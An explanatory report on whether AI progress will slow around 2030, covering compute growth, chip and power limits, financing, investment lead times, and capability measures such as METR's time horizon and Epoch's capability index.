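# When AI progress might slow down: forecasts and disagreements for the next five to ten years

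## What is a slowdown in AI progress, and what do researchers disagree about?

Artificial intelligence has improved fast since the early 2010s, when researchers began to train large neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds it examples, grades its outputs and adjusts the numbers to improve later outputs. Among the many causes of AI's improvement, the steadiest has been growth in computing power, or compute. Developers have increased the compute they use to train leading models more than fourfold a year, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review of the evidence that the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026.

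Growth at that speed has to end at some point, because chip production, electricity and money are limited. Many researchers therefore expect AI progress to slow near the end of this decade, but they disagree about how long the slowdown would last. Since November 2026, when evidence appeared that AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company, some of them also doubt that a slowdown will happen at all.

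### Slower growth and no growth

A slowdown in AI progress means that AI capabilities keep improving, but more slowly than before.

Training compute illustrates the difference. It is the total number of operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. If training compute multiplies by g every year, a hundredfold rise takes ln 100 / ln g years, which is 2.9 years at 5x a year, 4.2 years at 3x and 6.6 years at 2x. A fall from 5x to 2x would be a severe slowdown, yet after ten years at 2x the largest training run would still be about a thousand times bigger than at the start, compared with about ten million times bigger at 5x. In *AI in 2040*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman say that GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as OpenAI's earlier GPT-2, which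 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs.

Limits on inputs would force developers to slow down. Developers or governments could also slow progress deliberately, which raises different questions.

### What goes into progress

Forecasters usually count five inputs to AI progress: training compute, compute for experiments, algorithmic progress, data and researchers. These inputs depend on one another, and much of the dispute is about how they do so.

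Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Training compute has also grown about fourfold a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, has risen about twelvefold a year.

However, better methods come largely from experiments, which also need chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a small model of this, in which capability depends on the product A × C, where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. The growth of A depends on how much compute goes into experiments and how much harder each new idea is to find than the last. Compute therefore affects capability both directly and through the discoveries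 it makes possible. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* goes further, and treats algorithms and data as important mainly because they let developers use more compute.

The simple version of this model leaves out researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, and its main rivals more than tripled their staff over that time. If ideas get harder to find, steady algorithmic progress needs a workforce that keeps multiplying, and the supply of people to hire is limited. A few years ago, when training mostly meant predicting text from the internet, data looked like the limit AI would reach first. Developers have since found that a model can generate its own practice material in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Data may still be scarce for work that nobody can check quickly.

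Published growth rates for compute also measure different things. A company's compute stock is all the computing capacity it has at a given time, and any one training run uses only part of it for part of the year. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the growth of OpenAI's stock at about 2.2x a year, and noted that leading developers could still scale training compute at 5x a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. Training runs had also been getting longer, and Edelman estimated that training compute would otherwise grow by only 2.5x to 3x a year. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* show that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, while spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and 3x at OpenAI. The gap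 between 5x for training runs and 2.5x for chip sales is not evidence of a slowdown, because the two rates measure different quantities.

### Two measures of capability

Inputs matter for what they produce, and that is harder to measure. Two yardsticks dominate the discussion.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on a set of tasks, gives AI models the same tasks, and fits a curve to how the models' success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon indicates the difficulty of the tasks,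 and the model usually needs much less than two hours to do them. The model also doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, as an example. Of the tasks around that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

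The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, by a METR researcher, extends both trends to the point where a model can do a month of work (167 hours). Models would reach that point by the end of 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, and by the end of 2029 at the older rate. A return to the older rate would be a large slowdown compared with the last two years but normal for the years before them, so whether a forecaster calls it a slowdown depends on the baseline they use.

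The time horizon leaves out a great deal of ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria that a computer can score, and need little knowledge of what came before. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and operating a computer, and notes that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over. A model that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to repair. The measurements are also imprecise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the central estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty hours.

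Imprecision in a single value has less effect on the slope across many models, which is what matters here. A more serious problem is that the tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The best models have passed that mark. If their progress slowed next year, the 50% horizon might not show it.

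The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no such ceiling. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score. When several models have taken the same two benchmarks, Epoch can infer which is harder, so it can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The index included 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score has no meaning on its own, though a change in the slope of the trend does. When Epoch launched the index, five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a rise of 15 points a year corresponds to a doubling every four months, and a rise half as fast corresponds to a doubling every eight months.

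The index inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can train for the tests, which inflates their models' scores. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a deeper objection, that equal steps on the index are equal only because of assumptions in the statistical model. IQ has a similar problem, since nobody can show that the step from 115 to 130 is the same amount of intelligence as another 15-point step. Whether the index's curve bends therefore depends partly on how its makers defined the scale. The objection is fair, but it matters less for comparisons over a few years than over decades. It is also a reason to look at several measures together, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did when it found strong evidence of a recent acceleration in three of four measures. Epoch attributed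 that acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

### Two feedback loops

AI is a product of these inputs, but it can also add to them. Two such feedback loops matter to the disagreement about a slowdown.

In the software feedback loop, AI improves AI research, which produces better AI without needing more chips. A model writes the code for an experiment, suggests a change to the training method or investigates why a training run went wrong. This speeds up algorithmic progress, so the next model is a better research assistant. Each cycle takes about as long as some experiments and a training run, and leading developers rarely train for more than a few months.

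In the economic feedback loop, AI raises revenue or output, which pays for and builds more compute, which produces better AI. This is already happening. 80,000 Hours estimates that revenue from the leading AI models is about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually for over four years, and a good part of that money goes back into chips. But construction time limits how fast the loop can run. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five. Investors also tend to wait for the returns on one round of spending before they commit to a round ten times larger.

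Those returns depend on customers finding work that AI does reliably enough to be worth paying for, and then reorganising around it. AI would probably have to take over a large part of ordinary work, including some of the building, before the economic loop could speed progress up rather than just fund the present pace. Forecasters therefore usually expect this loop to become strong later than the software loop.

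The loops are not fully separate. Experiments use chips, so a shortage of compute could hold back the software loop even with an unlimited supply of artificial researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume this in their main model, so it rules out a runaway software loop by assumption.

### The case for a slowdown, and its rivals

The first argument for a slowdown is that recent growth has drawn on sources that developers can use only once. AI chips' share of the world's most advanced chip production has grown to around half, so it can double only about once more. Training runs have grown to several months, and developers gain little by making them longer. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, has gone from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to the majority of it now, so it can no longer grow much faster than the total.

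The inputs to AI progress are growing unusually quickly, but they cannot keep doing so after about 2028 to 2030. Compute can then grow only as fast as companies build chip factories, the machines inside them and the power stations to run the chips. In one scenario from 80,000 Hours, chip production rises by 20% a year from 2029 and chips become 30% more efficient each year, so compute grows by about 50% a year. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing fast. The feedback loops that could restore the pace are not yet strong enough, because AI still works mainly as an assistant in research and its reliable uses in the economy are mostly short, well-defined tasks.

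This argument is strong on inputs but weaker on timing. Some years ago CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made a similar case based on the cost of training, the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors. It thought the slowdown might already have begun, but training compute kept growing. The 80,000 Hours article itself does not treat the slowdown as settled, and gives very rough odds of 40% to a fast scenario in which AI has transformative effects within a few years.

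Three other views compete with this one.

- The software loop takes over before the limits on compute bind, as Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a response to METR's finding of November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.
- Growth tapers without any clear break, like the path that Ege Erdil sketches in Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, where the growth rate of AI revenue falls by around 30% with each doubling.
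- Capability in real work is already growing more slowly than the charts suggest, because the charts rest on tasks that are easy to check, a limitation that METR concedes for its Anthropic estimate too, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

Three questions determine which of these views is right. The first is when compute growth will fall. The answer depends on whether "compute" refers to chip production, one company's stock of chips or the largest training run, since growth in these can slow years apart.

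Whitfill and colleagues derive that if growth in compute halves, growth in AI capability, measured by the time horizon, halves too. This result holds only if compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Anyone who thinks AI labour can substitute for experiments that there isn't enough compute to run will expect a smaller drop.

Researchers also disagree about when each loop will become strong. If the software loop can make up for slower compute growth by 2028, the slowdown may never appear in the measurements. If it can't, and the economic loop doesn't become strong until the late 2030s, the slowdown could last most of a decade.

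## Why might the growth of computing power slow around 2030, and has it begun to?

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. How long that growth can last depends on which parts of it developers can sustain, how fast companies can build chip factories, data centres and power stations, and how much money investors will put into them.

### What the growth consists of

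Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's breakdown of the growth in training compute for leading models since 2018. The number of chips in a training cluster grew about 1.7x a year, the length of a training run about 1.5x, and the speed of each chip about 1.4x. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6x a year. The fivefold rate covers a later period and only language models, so the two figures need not match.

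Developers will reach the limit on how long they can train a model before they exhaust the other ways to increase training compute. If training runs started at three months and grew 1.5x longer each year, they would last almost two years after five years. Nobody would want to train for that long, because a run mostly uses the chips and methods available when it starts, and both improve quickly.

The best length for a training run depends on how fast effective compute grows. If a model has to be ready on a fixed date, a run of T years must start T years before it. If the effective compute available per month grows by a factor of e^g each year, and the run keeps the chips and methods it starts with, its total effective compute is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. More and faster chips increase effective compute about 2.4x a year and better algorithms another 3x, or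 about 7x in total, so g is about 2 and the best length is about six months. Somewhat longer runs are worthwhile if developers add chips or change methods partway through, or if growth slows. At only 3x a year, for example, the best length would be about eleven months. But the gain from lengthening runs is small, and developers can make it only once.

Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 2.4x a year, close to the 2.5x to 3x that Edelman estimated. According to Heffernan, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has also risen 2.5x a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing about 1.6x. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the largest of these machines as having more than 100,000 AI chips, costing billions of dollars and using as much power as a medium-sized city.

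Small differences in the yearly growth rate compound into large ones by 2030. The biggest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5e26 FLOP, which is a 5 followed by 26 zeros. If that grows 5x a year, the biggest run of 2030 would use about 1.6e30 FLOP. At 3x a year it would use 1.2e29, and at 2x it would use 1.6e28, about a hundredth of the 5x figure. Even at 2x, the run would use about 800 times as much compute as GPT-4, which used about 2e25 FLOP.

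### The physical limits, as they looked in 2024 and as they look now

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing at 4x a year until 2030. That is faster than the growth of mobile phone use in the 1980s (2x a year) or human genome sequencing around 2010 (3.3x). The paper concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, given limits on power, chip production, data and the speed at which chips can exchange information. A developer starting from 5e26 FLOP in 2025 would need growth of 3.3x a year to reach that estimate, while growth of 5x a year would exceed it eightfold.

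The Decoder reported that power and chip production looked like the biggest obstacles. Meta's Llama 3 405B model needed about 27 megawatts (MW) to train, according to notes on a talk about the research (kb.iter.ca, 2024). With the same chips and run length, a run 5,000 times larger would need 135 gigawatts (GW). Under the talk's assumptions, chips would become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would double efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to 5.6 GW. No single power plant could supply that much to a data centre, so developers would have to spread a run over several sites or draw on the grid.

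Since then, developers have secured power faster than that calculation might suggest. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025) listed five American sites due to pass 1 GW in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Each company would then have about as much power as the hypothetical 2030 training run needed, although that power is spread across many sites and much of it serves customers.

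The national electricity supply is a harder problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 even if chip sales stay at their current level, and that another tenfold increase by 2030 would require at least 40%. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI models, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price, but they would still have to wait for new power plants.

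Chip production has changed more. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's leading AI chips, used to devote most of its advanced capacity to mobile phones, so AI could grow by taking over existing production lines. AI now uses around half of that capacity. The shortages have also shifted to other stages of production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks of 2025. High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and packaging joins the two. Neither requires the most advanced chip factories, so companies can probably relieve these shortages sooner than a shortage of processors.

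TSMC plans to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and customers are still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. It spent $150 billion over the last five years. A new factory takes four to five years, so much of the capacity TSMC starts building now will not produce chips until about 2030.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that training text would run out sooner than people thought. Many leading models now send each piece of text through only a small part of the network. This saves compute, but such a model needs up to six times as much text for each parameter it uses. Nesov estimated that a 4e27 FLOP training run, about the largest he expected in 2026, could need 400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and that a 5e28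 FLOP run could need 1,400 trillion. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion tokens, and repeating them five times would bring the total to only 200 trillion.

Nesov also doubted that reinforcement learning would make up for the slowdown, because early studies suggested that it mostly brought out abilities a model already had. Progress in mathematics and programming counts against this doubt, since models have improved faster there than even optimists forecast. The doubt may still be justified for work that a computer cannot check.

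The fourth limit remains almost untested. During training, thousands of chips process a batch of examples, combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. With more chips, each has less to do per batch, and eventually they spend longer exchanging data than calculating. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024), also from Epoch AI, puts the start of serious trouble at about 2e28 FLOP and a "latency wall" at about 2e31. The lower figure is a tenth of the run Epoch had called feasible earlier that year. Developers could get past it by using much larger batches, if the model still learned as much from each example. If training runs grow 5x a year from 5e26 FLOP in 2025, they would reach 2e28 in a little over two years. At 3x a year, they would take three to four years.

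### How the money could run out

Developers can reach physical limits only with enough funding. Nesov argued in 2025 that funding would stop growing around the end of the decade, before developers reached those limits.

He compared three generations of training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Developers trained the leading models of 2024 on about 100,000 of the faster H100s. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to give OpenAI 400,000 to 500,000 of the still faster Blackwell chips in 2026. From the first system to the third, computing speed rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year.

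Most of that increase came from spending more. The computing power a dollar buys had been growing only about 1.4x a year, while the cost of a leading system rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, or about 2.35x a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4x a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

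Some readers thought this too pessimistic. One expected chip production to keep growing 1.3x a year and hardware to improve 1.2x a year, for combined growth of 1.56x, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. Chips could also become cheaper if Nvidia had to give up its large profit margins, but Nesov calculated that this would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The reader who expected 1.56x growth also estimated that AI used only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced production at the time. If that estimate and the current one of around half measure the same share, AI has used up most of the spare capacity in less than two years.

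Nesov's arithmetic holds up, but his ceiling on spending was a judgement about what investors would tolerate, and it now looks too low. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, so a $140 billion system in 2028 no longer seems excessive. A single $770 billion system would still cost most of what the industry now spends in a year. Money will probably run out a year or two later than he forecast, but the outlook for compute after that has changed less.

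Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, sees money as less of a constraint. Large technology companies can easily afford a $10 billion training run. Scaling up another hundredfold from the clusters they are now building would cost trillions, comparable to what countries invested in railways during the industrial revolution. AI revenue could pay for that if the current trend lasts a few more years. Todd still expects limits on chip production and power to slow the growth of compute after about 2028, and a shortage of new researchers to follow in the early 2030s.

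He therefore thinks continued rapid progress depends on AI becoming good enough to generate the revenue for its next round of training, and to take over some of the research, before these limits take effect. Simplifying a little, he concludes that the world will either reach AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly. By AGI he means a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. If it hasn't arrived by 2028–2032, he expects the yearly chance of reaching it to fall substantially, because developers will be adding compute and researchers more slowly.

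Many outcomes are possible between Todd's two. AI could earn trillions from programming and other well-defined work and still be far from AGI. Companies could then afford as many factories and power stations as the construction industry could build, and progress would slow only as much as construction limited it. Todd gives a 30% chance to a middle scenario that allows for something like this, in which progress starts to slow after 2029 but AI still has transformative effects before 2036.

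Investors could also lose confidence before any of these limits takes effect. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues point out in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the booms in railways, electrification and the early internet all led to downturns before the benefits arrived. Each technology was valuable, but companies had spent too much too early. AI companies have become more exposed to a similar reversal. The large cloud companies expanding computing capacity now spend most of their operating profits on capital investment, so further growth will increasingly depend on borrowing or new revenue.

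Observers disagree about how soon financing could limit the growth of computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, because a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion and demand could require nearly $7 trillion of investment by 2030. They differ partly because they looked at different companies. Anthropic's revenue is growing extremely fast, while the smaller cloud companies whose executives spoke to The Information have to raise money for data centres years before customers pay for them.

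If investors lost confidence, the world's stock of computing power would keep growing, but much more slowly. If yearly additions had been growing 2.5x a year and investors then held their spending flat, a dollar would still buy about 1.4x more computing each year. The total stock would therefore grow about 1.8x in the first year and 1.6x in the second, with growth gradually falling towards 1.4x a year. If investors instead cut their spending in half, growth would drop to about 1.4x immediately. These estimates ignore old chips that owners retire. Individual developers could be hit much harder. OpenAI and Anthropic are planning infrastructure that costs far more than they earn, and a developer that could not raise money might have to cancel its next cluster. Developers with their own cash, such as Google, could buy chips more cheaply.

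### How longer waits could slow investment

Growth in computing power could slow even if investors stay confident, because they tend to wait for the results of one round of spending before they commit to a much larger one. Epoch AI's 2025 essay on lead times argues that this wait will get longer each time. The lead time, from deciding on a larger investment to deploying the model it makes possible, rises with the size of the investment because larger amounts of compute require slower kinds of construction.

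| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

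A developer that needs a few hundred chips can reserve them from a cloud company within days. If it needs tens of thousands, it has to order them and wait about half a year. Beyond that, it needs new buildings, then new power plants. At $300 billion, it would need more chips than existing factories can make, even after their owners install more equipment. Across the table, spending rises by about four tenfold increases and the wait grows by about four and a half years, or roughly a year per tenfold increase.

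This delay adds up over time. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025 and was growing it 2.2x a year. At that rate, its stock would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but with longer lead times, Epoch puts the date at around 2035.

The essay describes this adjustment only briefly, but a simple version of it gives nearly the same date. It assumes that each round of investment multiplies the stock by 2.2, that the round starting in mid-2025 takes a year, and that every tenfold increase in the stock makes a round a year longer. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so each round lasts about four months longer than the one before. The first rounds are only slightly delayed, but the fifth takes more than two years.

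| Stock of compute | Date at a steady 2.2x a year | Date if each round takes four months longer |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| $350 billion | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| $770 billion | mid-2030 | late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2034 |

Growth in the stock of computing power falls from 2.2x a year to about 1.4x by the early 2030s. This is nearly the same rate as in Nesov's argument, though in this version investors remain willing to pay.

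The delay could be anywhere from one to five years, depending largely on a number that the essay gives inconsistently. Its main estimate is about a year of extra lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. Near the end, though, it says the increase in lead time could plausibly be "4 months instead of 8 months", as if eight months had been the main estimate. In the simple version above, eight months per tenfold increase would bring the trillion-dollar stock forward to about mid-2033, and four months to early 2032.

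The paper also lists several objections to its own argument. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in Tennessee, with over 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money. A government could pay for everything at once, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. With better benchmarks, investors might be able to predict what a model will earn before it is deployed, instead of waiting for the returns. In the longer term, robots could speed up construction.

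Colossus, the best-known of these examples, shows that a determined company can build one data centre quickly, but that doesn't help much if the next step requires a new chip factory. Meta expected its much larger Hyperion site to take four to five years. A bigger problem for the argument is that investors may not wait to see the results of one round before committing to the next. Lead times would then delay each project without reducing the growth rate, because companies can have several generations of data centres under construction at once.

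### What the data showed by late 2026

The lead-time argument implied that growth would start to fall below 2.2x a year at about this time, but so far investors have kept funding faster growth. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

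Worldwide growth has been slower and steadier. Chip sales have grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips when Epoch made the estimate.

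Whether growth appears to have slowed depends partly on the period compared. Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* reported an earlier Epoch estimate that total capacity had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. The difference between that figure and the later 2.5x doesn't establish a recent slowdown, because the earlier figure includes the surge of 2023 and measures total capacity in use, while the later one measures new sales. Growth did slow after 2023, but there is not yet enough data to tell whether it has slowed further since then.

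Other measures give mixed evidence of a slowdown. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. But in a newsletter that appears in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch expects no site much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend. This pause could delay the largest training runs that need a single site, but it would have little effect on the world's total computing power.

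Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than any of these figures. Agents need chips that can hold long documents in memory and serve many requests at once, so operations per second are a poor guide to a chip's usefulness to them. By an index that Epoch designed for this purpose, capacity grew 4.6x in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. Much of the difference came from the move from Nvidia's H200 chip to its GB300. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the technology site ixbt.com, puts the GB300's agent capacity at eight times the H200's, but its successor's at only about 2.2 times the GB300's. Epoch therefore expects growth to slow. The index is theoretical, and when Epoch checked it against a real model, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output.

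The strongest evidence that supply is holding back the growth of computing power comes from demand. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. A model first reads the user's input, which takes mostly calculation, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which depends mostly on how fast memory can deliver data. They modelled both stages and corrected the results against real measurements. By their estimate, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short inputs and 500 million for very long ones. This capacity is growing about 3.4x a year.

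They estimated that demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and growing about 10x a year. The ranges for supply and demand overlap, so there may have been no general shortage when they wrote. But demand was growing so much faster than supply that even a tenfold surplus would disappear in about two years.

Their estimate of demand is much weaker than their estimate of supply. It relies on token counts from Google and other companies, which mix small models with large ones, and a small model needs far fewer chips to produce the same number of tokens. The gap is probably narrower than their figures of 10x for demand and 3.4x for supply. Prices are better evidence because they don't depend on token counts. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, although chips normally lose value as they age. *AI's compute wars* (Axios,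 2026) reported that Anthropic also lacked the capacity to meet demand, and that its customers ran into usage limits and outages.

In 2026, then, the growth of compute depended more on how much companies could build than on how much investors would pay for. This supports Todd's version of the slowdown over Nesov's, at least for now. The shortage also gives companies a strong reason to build faster, but in the short term it could slow training in particular, because developers can't train their next models on chips that are serving paying customers.

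Capital spending has kept pace so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before and almost exactly what Epoch had projected. The brief projects more than $1 trillion in 2027. The large cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year, and Heffernan cites an Epoch estimate that a dollar has bought about 49% more AI computing each year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that the computing power purchased grows about 2.5x a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth in chip sales that Epoch observed.

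Spending growth of 70% a year would be difficult to sustain. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027, that rate would bring it to $1.7 trillion in 2028, $2.9 trillion in 2029 and $4.9 trillion in 2030, which is close to 5% of what the world now produces in a year. If spending instead grew 20% a year after 2027, the amount of compute added each year would grow about 1.8x annually, and if spending stayed flat, about 1.5x.

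OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than these rates for a while because they still use only a small part of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that they had 15–20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half. If the two companies start from 20% and their computing power grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, they will use about 40% of the total after two and a half years and 80% after five. If the world's total grows only 2.5x a year, in line with recent chip sales, they will reach 80% in about three years. They can rent data centres that others have already built, as Anthropic did when it took over the whole of Colossus 1 from xAI, which is one reason their figures don't yet show the slowdown that the lead-time argument predicts.

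OpenAI's plans already include slightly slower growth. Its data centre power roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching 1.9 GW, and it forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power would grow 2.5x a year. Its computing capacity would grow somewhat faster, because newer chips use less energy per operation. 80,000 Hours says a gradual slowdown in compute growth from about 2028 would roughly match OpenAI's forecasts.

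Once the largest developers use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. On the figures above, that would happen between about 2029 and 2031. Continuing to grow 4x a year after that would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from $1 trillion or more. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically by then.

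## How much would slower growth in compute slow AI capabilities?

AI progress might slow less than growth in compute does, because better methods account for nearly half of the growth in effective compute. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on whether methods would keep improving at the present pace if developers could no longer multiply the compute they use for experiments.

### A model in which capability follows compute

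Whitfill and colleagues assume that they would not. Their model starts from the observation that METR's time horizon and the compute used for AI research, including both experiments and training runs, each grew at a steady rate up to 2025.

With A for the quality of the algorithms and C for training compute, the horizon grows like this:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

These growth rates are measured on a log scale, so 4x a year is exactly twice as fast as 2x a year. The constant γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The paper estimates it at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same methods would make the horizon about 2.8 times longer. If compute grew 4x a year and methods did not improve, the horizon would double only about every 13 months, so any faster growth has to come from better methods.

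Because ideas get harder to find, A can keep growing steadily only if the compute for experiments keeps multiplying. In the model, the growth of A settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of experimental compute. If experiments and training each keep a constant share of a company's research compute, both terms in the brackets are then proportional to the growth of the total. That gives the paper's central result:

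future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Suppose compute growth falls from 4x a year to 2x. The logarithm of 2 is half the logarithm of 4, so a time horizon that doubled every four months would double every eight. Going from 16 hours, about the most METR can measure reliably, to 167 hours, a month of work, takes 3.4 doublings. That would take 13.5 months at the old pace and about 27 at the new one.

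### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI, which has the longest record of both compute and time horizons. They reconstructed its spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and left out the compute that serves customers. To convert dollars into FLOP, they made some guesses about which chips OpenAI used, how heavily it used them and what they cost. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which The Information had reported in September 2025, and assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. On this projection, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and more slowly after that.

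| Milestone | Success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One week of work | 50% | 2 years |
| One month of work | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month of work | 80% | 7 years |

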